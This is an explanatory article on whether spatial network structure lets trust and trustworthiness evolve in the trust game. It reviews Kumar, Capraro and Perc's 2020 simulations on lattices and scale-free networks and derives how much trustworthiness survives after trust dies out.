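# Trust and trustworthiness on lattices and random networks: does spatial structure alone let trust evolve?

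## The trust game, the networks and the rules of the simulations

In the trust game, one player, the trustor, may pass part of a sum of money to a stranger, the trustee. The money passed is multiplied, and the trustee then either sends back a share or keeps it all. Economists use the game to measure trust in the laboratory. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviour spreads when individuals copy those who do well, use it to study how trust could have arisen.

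In simulated populations where anyone may meet anyone, trust dies out. Cooperation in simpler games dies out too, but it often survives when players sit on a grid or another fixed network and deal only with their neighbours. Researchers disagree about whether fixed networks also let trust survive. Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, found that lattices and random networks alone do not, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, found that a square lattice can if trustors and trustees are separate players. Much of the disagreement comes from details of the models, such as who plays which role and who copies whom.

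### The game and its payoffs

The standard version of the trust game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). The experimenters paired strangers anonymously, gave each player $10, and let the first pass any part of it to the second. They tripled whatever the first player passed, and the second player then chose how much to send back. There was no later round, no contract and no way to punish. The economist David Kreps had already devised a simpler game in which each player makes a single yes-or-no choice (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019, *Trust Games and Beyond*).

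Most simulations combine the two, using yes-or-no choices and a multiplied transfer. Here, the trustor starts with an endowment of 1 and the trustee with nothing. A trusting trustor hands over a share x of the endowment. This transfer is multiplied by u, which is 3 in the classic game, so the trustee receives ux. A trustworthy trustee returns a share r of that amount, and an untrustworthy one returns nothing. Each cell below gives the trustor's payoff, then the trustee's.

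| | Trustee returns | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | 1 − x + urx, (1 − r)ux | 1 − x, ux |
| Trustor does not trust | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

With x = 1, u = 3 and r = 0.5, the trustor and the trustee each end with 1.5 if the trustor trusts and the trustee is trustworthy. If the trustee betrays the trustor, the trustor ends with 0 and the trustee with 3. If the trustor does not trust, the trustor keeps 1 and the trustee has 0.

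The trustor profits from trusting a trustworthy trustee only if the return exceeds the transfer, which means ur > 1, or r > 1/u. In the classic game the trustee therefore has to return more than a third of the multiplied transfer. The players' combined payoff is 1 + (u − 1)x whether or not the trustee returns anything, because the money multiplies when the trustor sends it and the return only moves it between the players. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi point out that betrayal does reduce the combined payoff in Kreps's game, where the players earn 10 each if the trustee honours the trust, but the trustee earns 15 and the trustor −5 if not.

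The theoretical case against trusting starts with the last move and works backwards. A trustee who holds ux and cares only about money returns nothing, because ux is more than (1 − r)ux for any r above 0. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, because 1 is more than 1 − x. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best one available when it has to be made. The trustor ends up with 1 and the trustee with 0, when they could have had 1.5 each.

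In experiments, people do send money, and they return some of what they receive. In the 1995 experiment, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's teaching summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, *Trust games* (2011), pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent half of what they had and trustees returned 37% of what they could, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024). Some of this sending is generosity rather than trust in the strict sense. Among the 7,236 people whom Kovacs and colleagues studied in six countries, the best predictor of how much a trustor sent was how much the same person gave away in a game where the recipient had no move to make. Simulated players have no such generosity, so they keep sending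 money only because it has been profitable or by chance.

### Who meets whom

In a well-mixed population, any player can meet or imitate any other. A graph of a population has a dot for each player and a line between any two who can meet. For a well-mixed population this is the complete graph, in which a line joins every pair of dots. A population with spatial structure has a graph with far fewer lines, which stay fixed for the whole simulation. A player's degree, k, is the number of lines at that player's dot.

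Lattices are the most regular case, since every player has the same degree and the pattern repeats. On a square lattice each player has four neighbours (above, below, left and right), so k = 4. On a triangular lattice k = 6, and on a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice k = 3. Modellers usually join opposite borders of the lattice so that no player sits at an edge. On a triangular lattice any two neighbours share two other neighbours, while on square and hexagonal lattices they share none.

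The Erdős–Rényi random graph has no spatial geometry. It links every pair of players with the same small probability, so degrees vary, but not by much. Kumar and colleagues used a random graph of 500 players with an average degree close to 10. In a graph like that, nearly everyone has between 4 and 16 neighbours.

The number of neighbours per player is far more unequal in a scale-free network. The usual method, from Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, adds players one at a time and links each newcomer to a fixed number of existing players, chosen with probability proportional to the links they already have. Early arrivals keep collecting links, and the share of players with k neighbours falls off roughly as 1/k³. Kumar and colleagues gave their scale-free network the same size and average degree as their random graph. This takes about five links per newcomer, so more than half of the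 players have five to seven neighbours and a few hubs have several dozen.

### One step of a simulation

A simulation begins by giving each player a strategy, usually at random, and then repeats one small step a great many times.

1. Pick a player at random, and pick a second player as a possible model. On a network the model comes from a short list of nearby players. In a well-mixed population it can be anyone.
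2. Let both of them play the trust game with their partners, and add up or average what each one earns.
3. Let the first player copy the model's strategy with a probability that depends on the gap between the two payoffs.
4. Start again. After as many repetitions as there are players, everyone has had one chance to change on average, and modellers call this one full Monte Carlo step.

The probability in the third step nearly always comes from the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. In the form used by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, with K for the noise, it is

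$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\pi_{\text{own}} - \pi_{\text{model}})/K}}$$

where π stands for a payoff. Take a trusting trustor on a square lattice with x = 1, u = 3 and r = 0.5, two of whose four trustees are trustworthy. The four games bring in 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, an average of 0.75. A trustor who keeps the money earns 1. The gap is 0.25, and at K = 0.1 the trusting player copies the cautious one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 92%. If the cautious player happens to be the one updating, it copies the trusting player with probability 8%. So players do sometimes copy a worse earner. Equal payoffs give 50%, and a larger K pushes every probability towards 50%. At K = 10 the same gap of 0.25 yields 50.6%, which is close to weak selection, the limit in which payoffs barely affect who copies whom.

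Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all set K at 0.1, but K does not have quite the same effect in the two models. Wang and colleagues average a player's payoff over its four neighbours, while Kumar and colleagues have each of the two players being compared play four games and add up the payoffs. A gap of 0.25 in the average is a gap of 1 in the sum, at which the player copies the better earner 99.995% of the time. But Kumar and colleagues also draw the roles at random in each game, which adds a good deal of luck. Where nobody trusts, a player earns 1 for every game as trustor and 0 as trustee, so two players with the same strategy can end up several units apart. Summing the payoffs strengthens selection and the random roles weaken it, so it is hard to tell from K alone which model selects more strongly.

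Whether payoffs are summed or averaged matters even more where degrees differ, because a hub that sums its payoffs over dozens of neighbours can out-earn everyone else just by playing more games. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran their random and scale-free networks once with summed payoffs and once with each player's payoff divided by its degree.

The simulations also differ in population size. Kumar and colleagues put 500 players in their well-mixed population, ran the simulations for up to 10,000 full steps, and averaged over 5,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used square lattices with 300 or 600 players on a side, ran them for 10,000 full steps, and averaged over the last 5,000 steps. Size matters because a strategy that would do well in the long run can die out by chance in the first few steps, and imitation never brings back a strategy that nobody holds. Wang and colleagues guarded against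 this by starting most runs from four large blocks, one for each pairing of a trustor strategy with a trustee strategy, instead of placing the strategies at random.

### Why trust collapses when everyone meets everyone

A very large well-mixed population can be analysed without simulation. Suppose that trustors copy only trustors and trustees copy only trustees. Let p be the share of trustors who trust and q the share of trustees who return. A trusting trustor meets a trustworthy trustee with probability q and so earns 1 − x + qurx on average, while a trustor who keeps the money always earns 1. A trustee meets a trusting trustor with probability p, so returning earns p(1 − r)ux on average and betraying earns pux.

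The replicator equation, the standard description of imitation in a very large population, makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to its lead over the average payoff in its group. With two strategies in each role, Wang and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,x\,(qur - 1)$$

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -q(1-q)\,p\,urx$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is negative for every choice of x, u and r, provided that someone trusts and both kinds of trustee are present. Trustworthiness can only fall, because in a well-mixed population both kinds of trustee face the same mix of trustors, and a trustee who returns money always earns less than one who does not.

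In the first equation, trust spreads while q, the share of trustees who are trustworthy, is above 1/(ur), and declines when q is below it. With u = 3 and r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. If half of the trustors trust and 90% of the trustees are trustworthy at the start, trust spreads at first. Solving the two equations together gives a peak of about 59%. But trust rewards betrayal, so q keeps falling, and once it drops below two thirds, the share of trustors who trust shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues report this same end point, but they write that investing falls throughout, whereas their own equation allows the early rise.

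When nobody trusts any more, p is zero and the second equation gives no further change. No money reaches the trustees, so both of their strategies earn 0 and selection favours neither. In a finite population, their shares then change at random, a process called neutral drift. Some trustees may therefore remain trustworthy after trust has disappeared, although they have no money to return.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the stability of the no-trust state for u = 3 and x = 1, in a version of the game that also lets trustors pay for rewards. A few trusting trustors die out if 3rq < 1, which is the same condition as before, qur < 1. If drift raised q above this threshold, a trusting newcomer would earn more than the trustors around it. But under pure imitation no newcomer can appear, because a player can only adopt a strategy that someone else still has.

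### How a network can protect cooperators

The hope that a network might change this outcome comes from a simpler game, the donation game. A cooperator gives up an amount c to give another player a larger amount b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b and the cooperator earns −c. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors receive help equally often but only cooperators give it, so cooperators always earn c less than defectors and disappear.

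That equality does not hold on a network. Players copy their neighbours, so strategies cluster and cooperators end up with mostly cooperators as neighbours. They still pay c, but they receive b more often than defectors do. This mechanism, called spatial reciprocity, requires no memory, reputation or punishment.

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues gave b/c > k as the condition for cooperation to have the advantage. The benefit-to-cost ratio has to exceed the number of neighbours, which is 3 on a hexagonal lattice, 4 on a square one and 6 on a triangular one. They defined cooperation as having the advantage if a single cooperator, placed at random among N players, takes over the population with a probability above 1/N, and a single defector among cooperators does so with a probability below 1/N. Either would have a 1/N chance if payoffs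 made no difference.

The rule depends on how players change strategy. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it for death-birth updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. (In a social reading, the player survives but adopts a neighbour's strategy.) They also assumed weak selection and a population much larger than k. Under these assumptions, when a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, which gives it an extra benefit of b. It also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it comes out ahead if b − ck is positive, which is the same as b/c > k.

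In simulations with 100 and 500 players, the rule b/c > k held well, and it held better in the larger populations. It also held approximately on random and scale-free networks, with k as the average degree. The condition appeared to be necessary but not always sufficient.

The threshold depends on the updating rule, and under some rules there is none. If a player may also keep its own strategy, in competition with those of its neighbours, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. If a player first reproduces in proportion to its fitness and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour, cooperation never has the advantage, whatever b and c are. The calculations in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) support this for a class of networks that includes the regular lattices. Under that kind of updating and weak selection, the condition for success on these networks is the same as in a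 well-mixed population.

This makes the rule a poor guide to the trust simulations, though papers on trust, including Zhang and colleagues', tend to cite it without its conditions. Under the Fermi rule a player compares itself with one neighbour rather than choosing among all of them, and selection is not weak when K = 0.1 and payoffs are around 1. The mechanism does carry over, because trusting and trustworthy players who end up side by side may earn enough from each other to persist.

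### Who is a trustor and who is a trustee

The trust game has two roles, unlike the donation game, in which everyone is in the same position. A modeller therefore has to decide how to assign the roles, and the literature contains three ways of doing so.

One approach, used by Kumar and colleagues, is to let every player take both roles. A strategy then specifies what to do as trustor and as trustee, which gives four strategies: TR trusts and returns, TB trusts and betrays, NR does not trust but would return, and NB does neither. The well-mixed argument still holds, because TB earns more than TR, and NB more than NR, as long as anyone trusts. Masuda and Nakamura (2012), in *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, argue that a game in which everyone takes both roles equally often is essentially a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the family of games that includes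 the donation game. They keep the roles separate in their own model because they study online marketplaces, where most people are mainly buyers or mainly sellers.

Wang and colleagues object instead to bundling a player's lending and borrowing strategies. A player who copies TB from a neighbour gets both halves, even if only one of them earned the neighbour its money, and it is not obvious why a person's habits as a lender and as a borrower should change together. There is some evidence that playing both roles affects real people too. In Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, how much trustees returned depended on whether subjects played both roles.

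Another solution is to make the role part of the strategy. Each player is an investor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee, and changes role by copying someone in another role. This set-up is common in games for groups of more than two players, and it is convenient because it turns the trust game into an ordinary game with three strategies. However, it also lets a trustee become an investor whenever investors are doing better, and Wang and colleagues doubt that people can change their social position so easily.

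The remaining solution is to fix the roles permanently, so that trustors copy only trustors and trustees copy only trustees, as in the two replicator equations. This is simple in a well-mixed population but awkward on a network, because each player needs neighbours in the other role to play with and players in its own role to learn from. Wang and colleagues solve the problem by dividing the square lattice like a chessboard, as Hauert and Szabó had described shortly before. Trustors sit on the white squares and trustees on the black. Each player plays with the four neighbours whose squares share a side with its own, which are all of the other colour, and copies from the four whose squares touch its own at a corner, which are all of the same colour. The number of squares along a side has to be even, or squares of the same colour would be side by side where the lattice wraps round.

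The chessboard set-up, which Wang and colleagues call "fortunate and incidental", allows only two roles. It also fails on a triangular lattice, where two neighbours of a player can also be neighbours of each other, so two colours cannot keep all neighbours apart.

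## The view that spatial structure alone does not let trust evolve

By 2020 researchers had found in simulations that networks favour cooperation, fairness in dividing money, the punishment of cheats and, in some cases, telling the truth. Kumar and colleagues tested whether networks also favour trust, in what they describe as the first systematic study of trust and trustworthiness on networks (*Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, August 2020). Trust died out on every lattice and on the random graph, for every investment and every return they tried. It survived only on a scale-free network, and only when players compared total earnings rather than earnings per neighbour.

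### The set-up

Kumar and colleagues fixed u at 3 and varied x, the share the trustor risks, and r, the share a trustworthy trustee returns, from 0 to 1 on a 20 by 20 grid. In roughly a third of the 400 combinations, r is below 1/u, so trusting loses money even when the trustee is trustworthy.

Each run begins with the four strategies (TR, TB, NR and NB) scattered at random, so about half of the players trust and about half would return. Roles in each game are also random, which makes comparisons between players' totals noisy. Once nobody trusts, two players with the same strategy end up with different totals 73% of the time, and if the poorer one is updating, it almost always copies the richer one. So players often copy someone who is richer only from having drawn the trustor's role more often. This luck favours no strategy, but it hides small differences between strategies, which are the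 only differences there are when x is small.

### Lattices and random graphs

In the well-mixed population, TR and TB ended at zero for every combination of x and r. With x = 1 and r = 0.5, this took about 40 full steps, after which about 85% of the players were NB and 15% NR. The share of NR players hardly depended on x but fell steadily as r rose, from about half when r was very small. A trustee gives up little by returning when r is small, and nothing once trust has gone.

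The square lattice changed almost nothing. TR and TB again fell to zero quickly, and the shares of NR and NB followed the same pattern across the grid. At x = 1 and r = 0.5, the share of NR players, who would return money but receive none because nobody sends any, ended about 5% higher than in the well-mixed population, and the share of NB was correspondingly lower. If the 5% is in percentage points, the lattices ended with about 20% NR and 80% NB.

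Kumar and colleagues describe the results for the triangular and hexagonal lattices as very similar and put the figures in the supplementary material. Agreement across the three lattices is stronger evidence than a result on one, because the number of neighbours doubles from three on the hexagonal lattice to six on the triangular one, and cooperation in simpler games usually does better with fewer neighbours. But the main text doesn't give densities for each lattice. The article also states that it has no data, so anyone who wants to compare the lattices more closely has to run the simulations again.

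Kumar and colleagues also show snapshots of a single run on a square lattice with 40 players on a side. In most runs the whole population ended up with one strategy, but they picked one of the few in which NB and NR both lasted. Each strategy forms clusters that hold for a while, and the two alternate in the patches between clusters. The snapshots jump from step 1 to step 2,000. If trust dies within the first few dozen steps, as it does in the well-mixed population, they miss the only period in which trusting players could have formed clusters and lost them. The snapshots therefore do little to explain why trust failed.

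A random start contains few such clusters, and they are small. With four strategies in equal numbers, a lattice of 1,600 players will contain about six two-by-two blocks of only TR players. A three-by-three block of them appears in fewer than one start in a hundred. Clusters can also grow during a run, but here they would have had to grow fast. A larger lattice would contain more of these blocks by chance, and a strategy needs only one of them to survive.

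On the random graph, trust also died out, whether players compared summed payoffs or payoffs divided by degree. Kumar and colleagues take this as further evidence that spatial correlations alone do not produce trust. The lattices provide stronger evidence, because trusting players have little chance to form clusters on a random graph. With 500 players and about 10 neighbours each, two neighbours of the same player are neighbours of each other only about 2% of the time. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda even models a well-mixed population as a random graph, on the grounds that cooperators cannot maintain tight clusters there. That may be too strong, since Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperation can succeed on random graphs if the benefit is large enough.

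### The exception on scale-free networks

Kumar and colleagues defend both ways of counting payoffs on networks where players differ in degree. They argue that dividing a player's payoff by their degree suits settings where people can see how well connected others are and so compare payoffs fairly, as on social media, while summing payoffs suits settings where people imitate whoever is successful without considering what resources that person had.

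With divided payoffs, the scale-free network gave almost the same result as the lattices, and trust disappeared. With summed payoffs, trust survived for some combinations of x and r. TB persisted when x was below 0.5, and did best when x was small and r was large. TR persisted only when x was small, and did best when r was small too. The approximate final shares for the combinations followed over time are below, next to those for the well-mixed population and the lattices.

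| Population | x | r | TR | TB | NR | NB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Lattices | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Scale-free, summed payoffs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| Scale-free, summed payoffs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15% | 20% | 25% | just under 40% |

At x = 1 and r = 0.5, summing payoffs made hardly any difference even on the scale-free network, except that a very small number of TB players survived. Wang and colleagues summarise the study as showing that trust cannot emerge on lattices but can on scale-free networks. They omit that this also requires summed payoffs and a fairly small investment.

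With small investments, trust survives but does not become more common than it was at the start of the run, when about half of the players trust. At x = 0.1 and r = 0.8, selection leaves trust nearly unchanged, at 47%, but reduces trustworthiness from about 50% to 7%. At r = 0.3, trust falls to 35% and trustworthiness to 40%. In both cases, trust remains far more common than on the lattices, where it goes to zero.

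At r = 0.3, a trustor who hands over 0.1 to a trustworthy trustee gets 0.09 back and ends with 0.99, less than the 1 it would have kept by not trusting. This setting has the most TR players, yet trusting leaves the trustor worse off whoever the trustee is, so the trustor's profit on the investment cannot explain why trust persists there.

### Why summing favours hubs

The likely explanation is that well-connected players earn so much from playing often that their strategy hardly matters. Masuda worked this out for the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, payoffs are positive on average and never negative, so a player with many neighbours accumulates a large total. Others then copy that player's strategy, although the total mostly reflects the number of games.

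To test this, Masuda subtracted a participation cost, h, from each player's payoff in every game. He used scale-free networks of 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average, and payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, h makes no difference, because it lowers every total equally. On the scale-free networks, cooperation flourished as long as h stayed below 0.24. Above that, hubs earned less than players with few neighbours and started copying them instead of being copied. At h = 1, the scale-free networks no longer had any advantage over networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

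The trust game rewards participation instead of charging for it, because the trustor receives a new endowment of 1 for every game. When nobody trusts and the roles are random, each game is worth half a unit to a player on average, so a hub with 50 neighbours earns about 25 and a player with six neighbours earns about 3. If the two are compared at K = 0.1, the hub almost never copies the player with fewer neighbours, and that player almost always copies the hub.

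(This assumes that players on the scale-free network play all their neighbours. Kumar and colleagues mention four games per player when they describe their method, but later speak of payoffs accumulated over all of a player's interactions with its neighbours. Hubs gain from summing only if they play more games than others, so the later description presumably applies here.)

If the hub trusts and all its trustees betray it, then with x = 0.1 it loses 0.1 in each of its 25 or so games as trustor. It still earns about 22.5, far more than any player with six neighbours. With x = 1 it invests its whole endowment each time and earns nothing as trustor. A hub can therefore keep trusting at little risk to its position only when x is small, which fits the finding that trust survives only for small investments.

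Returning money becomes cheaper in much the same way. At x = 0.1 the trustee receives 0.3, so returning 80% costs 0.24 per game and returning 30% costs 0.09. This is probably why so many more trustworthy players remain at r = 0.3.

If this account is right, summed payoffs mostly protect whatever strategies the hubs hold, including trust. The exception would then depend on players getting a new endowment for each neighbour, a feature of the game that has little to do with trust. Kumar and colleagues did not test a participation cost, but by the same arithmetic a cost of half a unit per game would cancel the hubs' advantage in a population where nobody trusts.

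### Cooperation on the same kind of network

Cooperation gets much more out of summed payoffs than trust does. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved step by step from summed to divided payoffs. (Matjaž Perc is also one of the three researchers behind the trust study.) They gave each player the payoff

$$\bar{P} = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)\frac{P}{k}$$

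where P is the sum over all neighbours, so that α = 1 means summed payoffs and α = 0 means payoffs divided by degree. In their version of the game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns b, and all other payoffs are 0. With α = 1, cooperators dominated for every b between 1 and 2. With α = 0, they practically died out once b exceeded 1.2, much as they do on networks where everyone has the same degree.

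They also traced who copies whom. With summed payoffs, players with many neighbours (hubs) hardly ever changed strategy, and players with few neighbours copied them, so each hub ended up surrounded by players using its own strategy. This helps a cooperating hub but hurts a defecting one, which no longer has anyone to exploit. When a cooperating hub eventually competes with a defecting one, the cooperator wins, and the defector's followers soon switch to cooperation. In one run at b = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched only after about 16,000 steps. With fully divided payoffs the direction of copying reversed, and only players with few neighbours passed on their strategies.

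A hub that does not trust is much harder to dislodge than a defecting hub. Once all its neighbours have copied it, a defecting hub earns 0 per game, while a hub that keeps its money still earns half a unit per game on average. With 50 neighbours, it earns 25 units in total, more than a player with six neighbours could earn even if all six trusted it and it betrayed them every time.

Only another hub can compete with a hub. At x = 0.1, a trusting hub with 50 trusting neighbours earns about 30, while a cautious hub with 50 cautious neighbours earns 25. A cautious hub with 60 neighbours would earn as much as the trusting hub, so the number of neighbours matters about as much as the strategy. A larger investment would widen the gap, with the trusting hub earning 75 at x = 1, but only once it had trusting neighbours. Early in the run, when half of the trustees betray, a trustor who invests everything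 at r = 0.5 earns 0.75 per game on average, while one who keeps the money earns 1.

This comparison is rough because the two studies differ in more than the game. Szolnoki and colleagues used networks with at least 5,000 players and an average degree of 4, while the trust study used 500 players and a degree of 10. Players in the Szolnoki study also never copied anyone who earned less. Szolnoki and colleagues ran their simulations for 20,000 to 100,000 steps before measuring, although a network of 500 players presumably settles sooner.

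Random graphs show a similar contrast. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) studies the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free and random graphs, and reports that summing payoffs rather than averaging them strongly increases cooperation over a considerable range of payoff values. In the trust study, the choice between summing and averaging made no difference on the random graph, because no player had enough extra neighbours to act as a trusting hub protected from the effects of betrayal.

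### One player who always trusts, and more noise

Kumar and colleagues added two short tests, both at x = 1 and r = 0.5, to see what else might help trust. In one, they placed a single "good samaritan", who always trusts and returns and never copies anyone, in a well-mixed population of 500. A small share of trusting players then survived among the other 499, where there had been none before.

The samaritan does not have to earn more than the others to be copied. One time in 16, a player who never trusts is the trustee in all four of its games, and it then earns nothing if nobody trusts it. If it compares itself with the samaritan at that point, it has at least an even chance of copying the samaritan. Trust still loses on average, but it can no longer disappear for good, because there is always a samaritan to copy. The test therefore avoids a limitation of pure imitation, and it involves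 no network.

In the other test they raised the noise K from 0.1 to 1, 10 and 100, apparently again in the well-mixed population. At K = 10, about 10% of the players trusted in the end, and about 1% were TR. (The formula that Kumar and colleagues print divides the whole exponential by K instead of the payoff difference. This is presumably a misprint, since at K = 10 it would make players copy an equal earner 91% of the time, rather than half of the time.)

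Kumar and colleagues describe this as trust evolving, but 10% is far below the level of trust expected by chance. If payoffs made no difference, each of the four strategies would on average keep its starting share of a quarter, and half of the players would trust. Kumar and colleagues themselves expect all four strategies to do equally well as K grows without limit. Noise weakens the selection against trust, but this test gives no evidence that it makes selection favour trust.

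### The asymmetry of the game

Kumar and colleagues conclude that "solely spatial structure does not lead to the evolution of trust", and they call the evidence conclusive. They also stress that trust and trustworthiness rarely survive together. They write that spatial structure generally helps cooperation but has very little effect on trust, probably because the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric and the trust game is not.

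They do not develop the explanation, but there is a good argument for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, clustering helps cooperators by placing them next to each other. In the trust game, a trustor benefits when its neighbours have a different trait, trustworthiness. Copying places trusting players next to each other, but this does not help a trustor if those neighbours betray it.

The roles also differ in that only the trustor's choice creates wealth, so a network has no extra gain to direct to trustworthy trustees. Betrayal can spread through a trusting neighbourhood without reducing its total wealth, and trustors start to lose by trusting only after it has spread. Once trust has gone, trustworthiness no longer earns a payoff that could bring trust back.

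However, the roles are less asymmetric in this model than in the trust game itself. Every player takes both roles, so Masuda and Nakamura consider the game essentially a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. A player who loses money as a trustor can recover it as a trustee. If asymmetry were the only reason trust fails to evolve, we would expect it to matter less here than in a model that keeps trustors and trustees separate.

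Kumar and colleagues also did not run a prisoner's dilemma as a control, on the same networks with the same noise and a comparable gain from cooperation. They rely on earlier studies for the contrast, and those studies do not always show cooperation doing well. In the simulations of Szolnoki and colleagues, cooperators without the help of summed payoffs needed the temptation to defect to be at most about 20% above the reward for cooperating. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that dividing payoffs by degree markedly reduces cooperation too, though it does not eliminate it in the work they cite. Trust may be fundamentally different from the prisoner's dilemma, or it may be a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs too unfavorable to cooperation for a lattice to help.

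The authors are more cautious about the scope of their result than the word "conclusive" suggests. They note that other networks or imitation rules might let trust evolve. They also suggest letting players switch strategy spontaneously, which their simulations rule out, and studying differences between individuals, such as age, status or kinship. They list reputation, reward and punishment, apology, forgiveness and guilt as mechanisms that might sustain trust in real life. Reputation seems likely to them because online marketplaces rely on ratings to show which sellers deserve trust.

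Two of the choices they held fixed could matter just as much. Players could not copy trustor and trustee strategies separately, so they could not learn to trust from one neighbour and to return money from another. They also never raised u above 3. The grid covers nearly every way of investing and dividing the money, but a unit of trust creates the same gain in all 400 combinations, and spatial reciprocity in simpler games depends above all on the size of that gain.

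## Why some trustworthiness remains after trust has died

Where trust dies out, selection works against trustworthiness until trust has gone and then stops, so the trustworthiness at the end is what remains of the half of the population that was trustworthy at the start. Kumar and colleagues write that trustworthiness "evolves with some probability" in these cases, which wrongly suggests that selection favoured it.

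### How far trustworthiness falls before trust dies

The two replicator equations for trustors and trustees are enough to work out how much should remain in a large well-mixed population. As before, p is the share of trustors who trust and q the share of trustees who return. Write a for ur, the amount a trustworthy trustee sends back per unit invested. The equation for q then becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = -a\,x\,p$$

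The total drop in the odds of meeting a trustworthy trustee therefore depends on the amount of trust, added up over time until trust disappears.

To find where the fall stops, divide the equation for p by the equation for q. Time drops out, and so does x:

$$\frac{dp}{dq} = -\frac{(1-p)(aq-1)}{a\,q(1-q)}$$

Moving everything with p to one side and everything with q to the other, and integrating, gives a quantity that keeps its starting value throughout:

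$$\ln q + (a-1)\ln(1-q) + a\ln(1-p) = \text{constant}$$

If half of the players trust and half return at the start, the constant is −2a ln 2. When trust has gone, p is 0 and the third term vanishes, so the remaining trustworthiness solves

$$q\,(1-q)^{a-1} = 4^{-a}$$

With u = 3 and r = 0.5, a is 1.5 and q comes out at 0.134. (There is a second solution near 0.98, but q can only fall from its starting value of a half.) At r = 1/3, where trusting a trustworthy trustee just breaks even, the answer is exactly a quarter. For other returns at u = 3:

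| r | Trustworthy share when trust has gone |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.6% |

The simulated share is about 50% for very small r and about 15% for r = 0.5. These values are close to the calculated ones, and the simulated share also falls steadily as r rises. The calculation includes no benefit to trustworthy players.

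Less trustworthiness remains when r is larger, for two reasons. Trustees give up more by returning, so they stop doing it sooner. Trusting also brings a higher payoff, so trust lasts longer and selection has more time to act on the trustees. At r = 1, trust first rises from 50% to about 53%, and almost no trustworthiness remains by the time trust has disappeared. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on lattices with separate trustors and trustees. Trust died out at both r = 0.2 and r = 0.6, but far fewer trustworthy trustees remained at 0.6.

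The investment x multiplies both equations, so it changes only how fast everything happens. At x = 0.1 the collapse takes ten times as long as at x = 1 and ends in the same place. This explains why the final share of trustworthy players in the simulations depends on r and hardly at all on x. By the same reasoning, u and r matter only through their product, so u = 6 with r = 0.25 should leave the same 13% as u = 3 with r = 0.5. Kumar and colleagues kept u at 3, so their simulations can't confirm this.

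The starting mix, however, matters a great deal. Suppose again that r = 0.5, and that we start with half of the trustees trustworthy but only 10% of the trustors trusting. Then about 38% of the trustees are still trustworthy when trust has gone. If 90% of the trustors trust at the start, only about 1% of the trustees are. Trustworthiness therefore ends up lower when there is more trust to begin with, which would be strange if selection were increasing trustworthiness.

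In populations where trust dies, much of the remaining trustworthiness is there only because trust died early, so its survival without trust needs no special explanation.

### Why the calculation also fits players with both roles

The replicator equations assume that players copy trusting and returning separately, but in the simulations of Kumar and colleagues, players copy both at once. Trustworthiness could then rise or fall just because of the trusting behaviour copied with it. For instance, in a population of only TR and NB players, trustworthiness would disappear when trust did.

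This does not happen if the four strategies start out equally common. Hashimoto (2013), in *Multigame Effect in Finite Populations Induces Strategy Linkage Between Two Games*, studied players who take part in two games at once and add up the payoffs. Under the replicator equation, one ratio of the four strategy shares never changes. In the trust game it is

$$\frac{\text{TR}\times\text{NB}}{\text{TB}\times\text{NR}}$$

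Hashimoto had two separate games in mind, but the proof requires only that a player's average payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each of its two choices. That holds here, because a player's choice as trustor doesn't affect what it earns as trustee. If the shares start equal, the ratio is always 1, so trustworthiness is equally common among players who trust and players who don't. Neither trait then spreads just because it is copied along with the other. Each player is the trustor in half of its games and the trustee in the rest, so both equations gain the same constant factor, which again affects only the speed.

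In a finite population the ratio does not stay exactly at 1. A random start with 500 players gives four groups of roughly 125, not exactly 125, and Hashimoto found that chance events in a finite population can push the ratio in a particular direction. (That result is for games in which both strategies persist in the long run, so it may not carry over to the trust game.)

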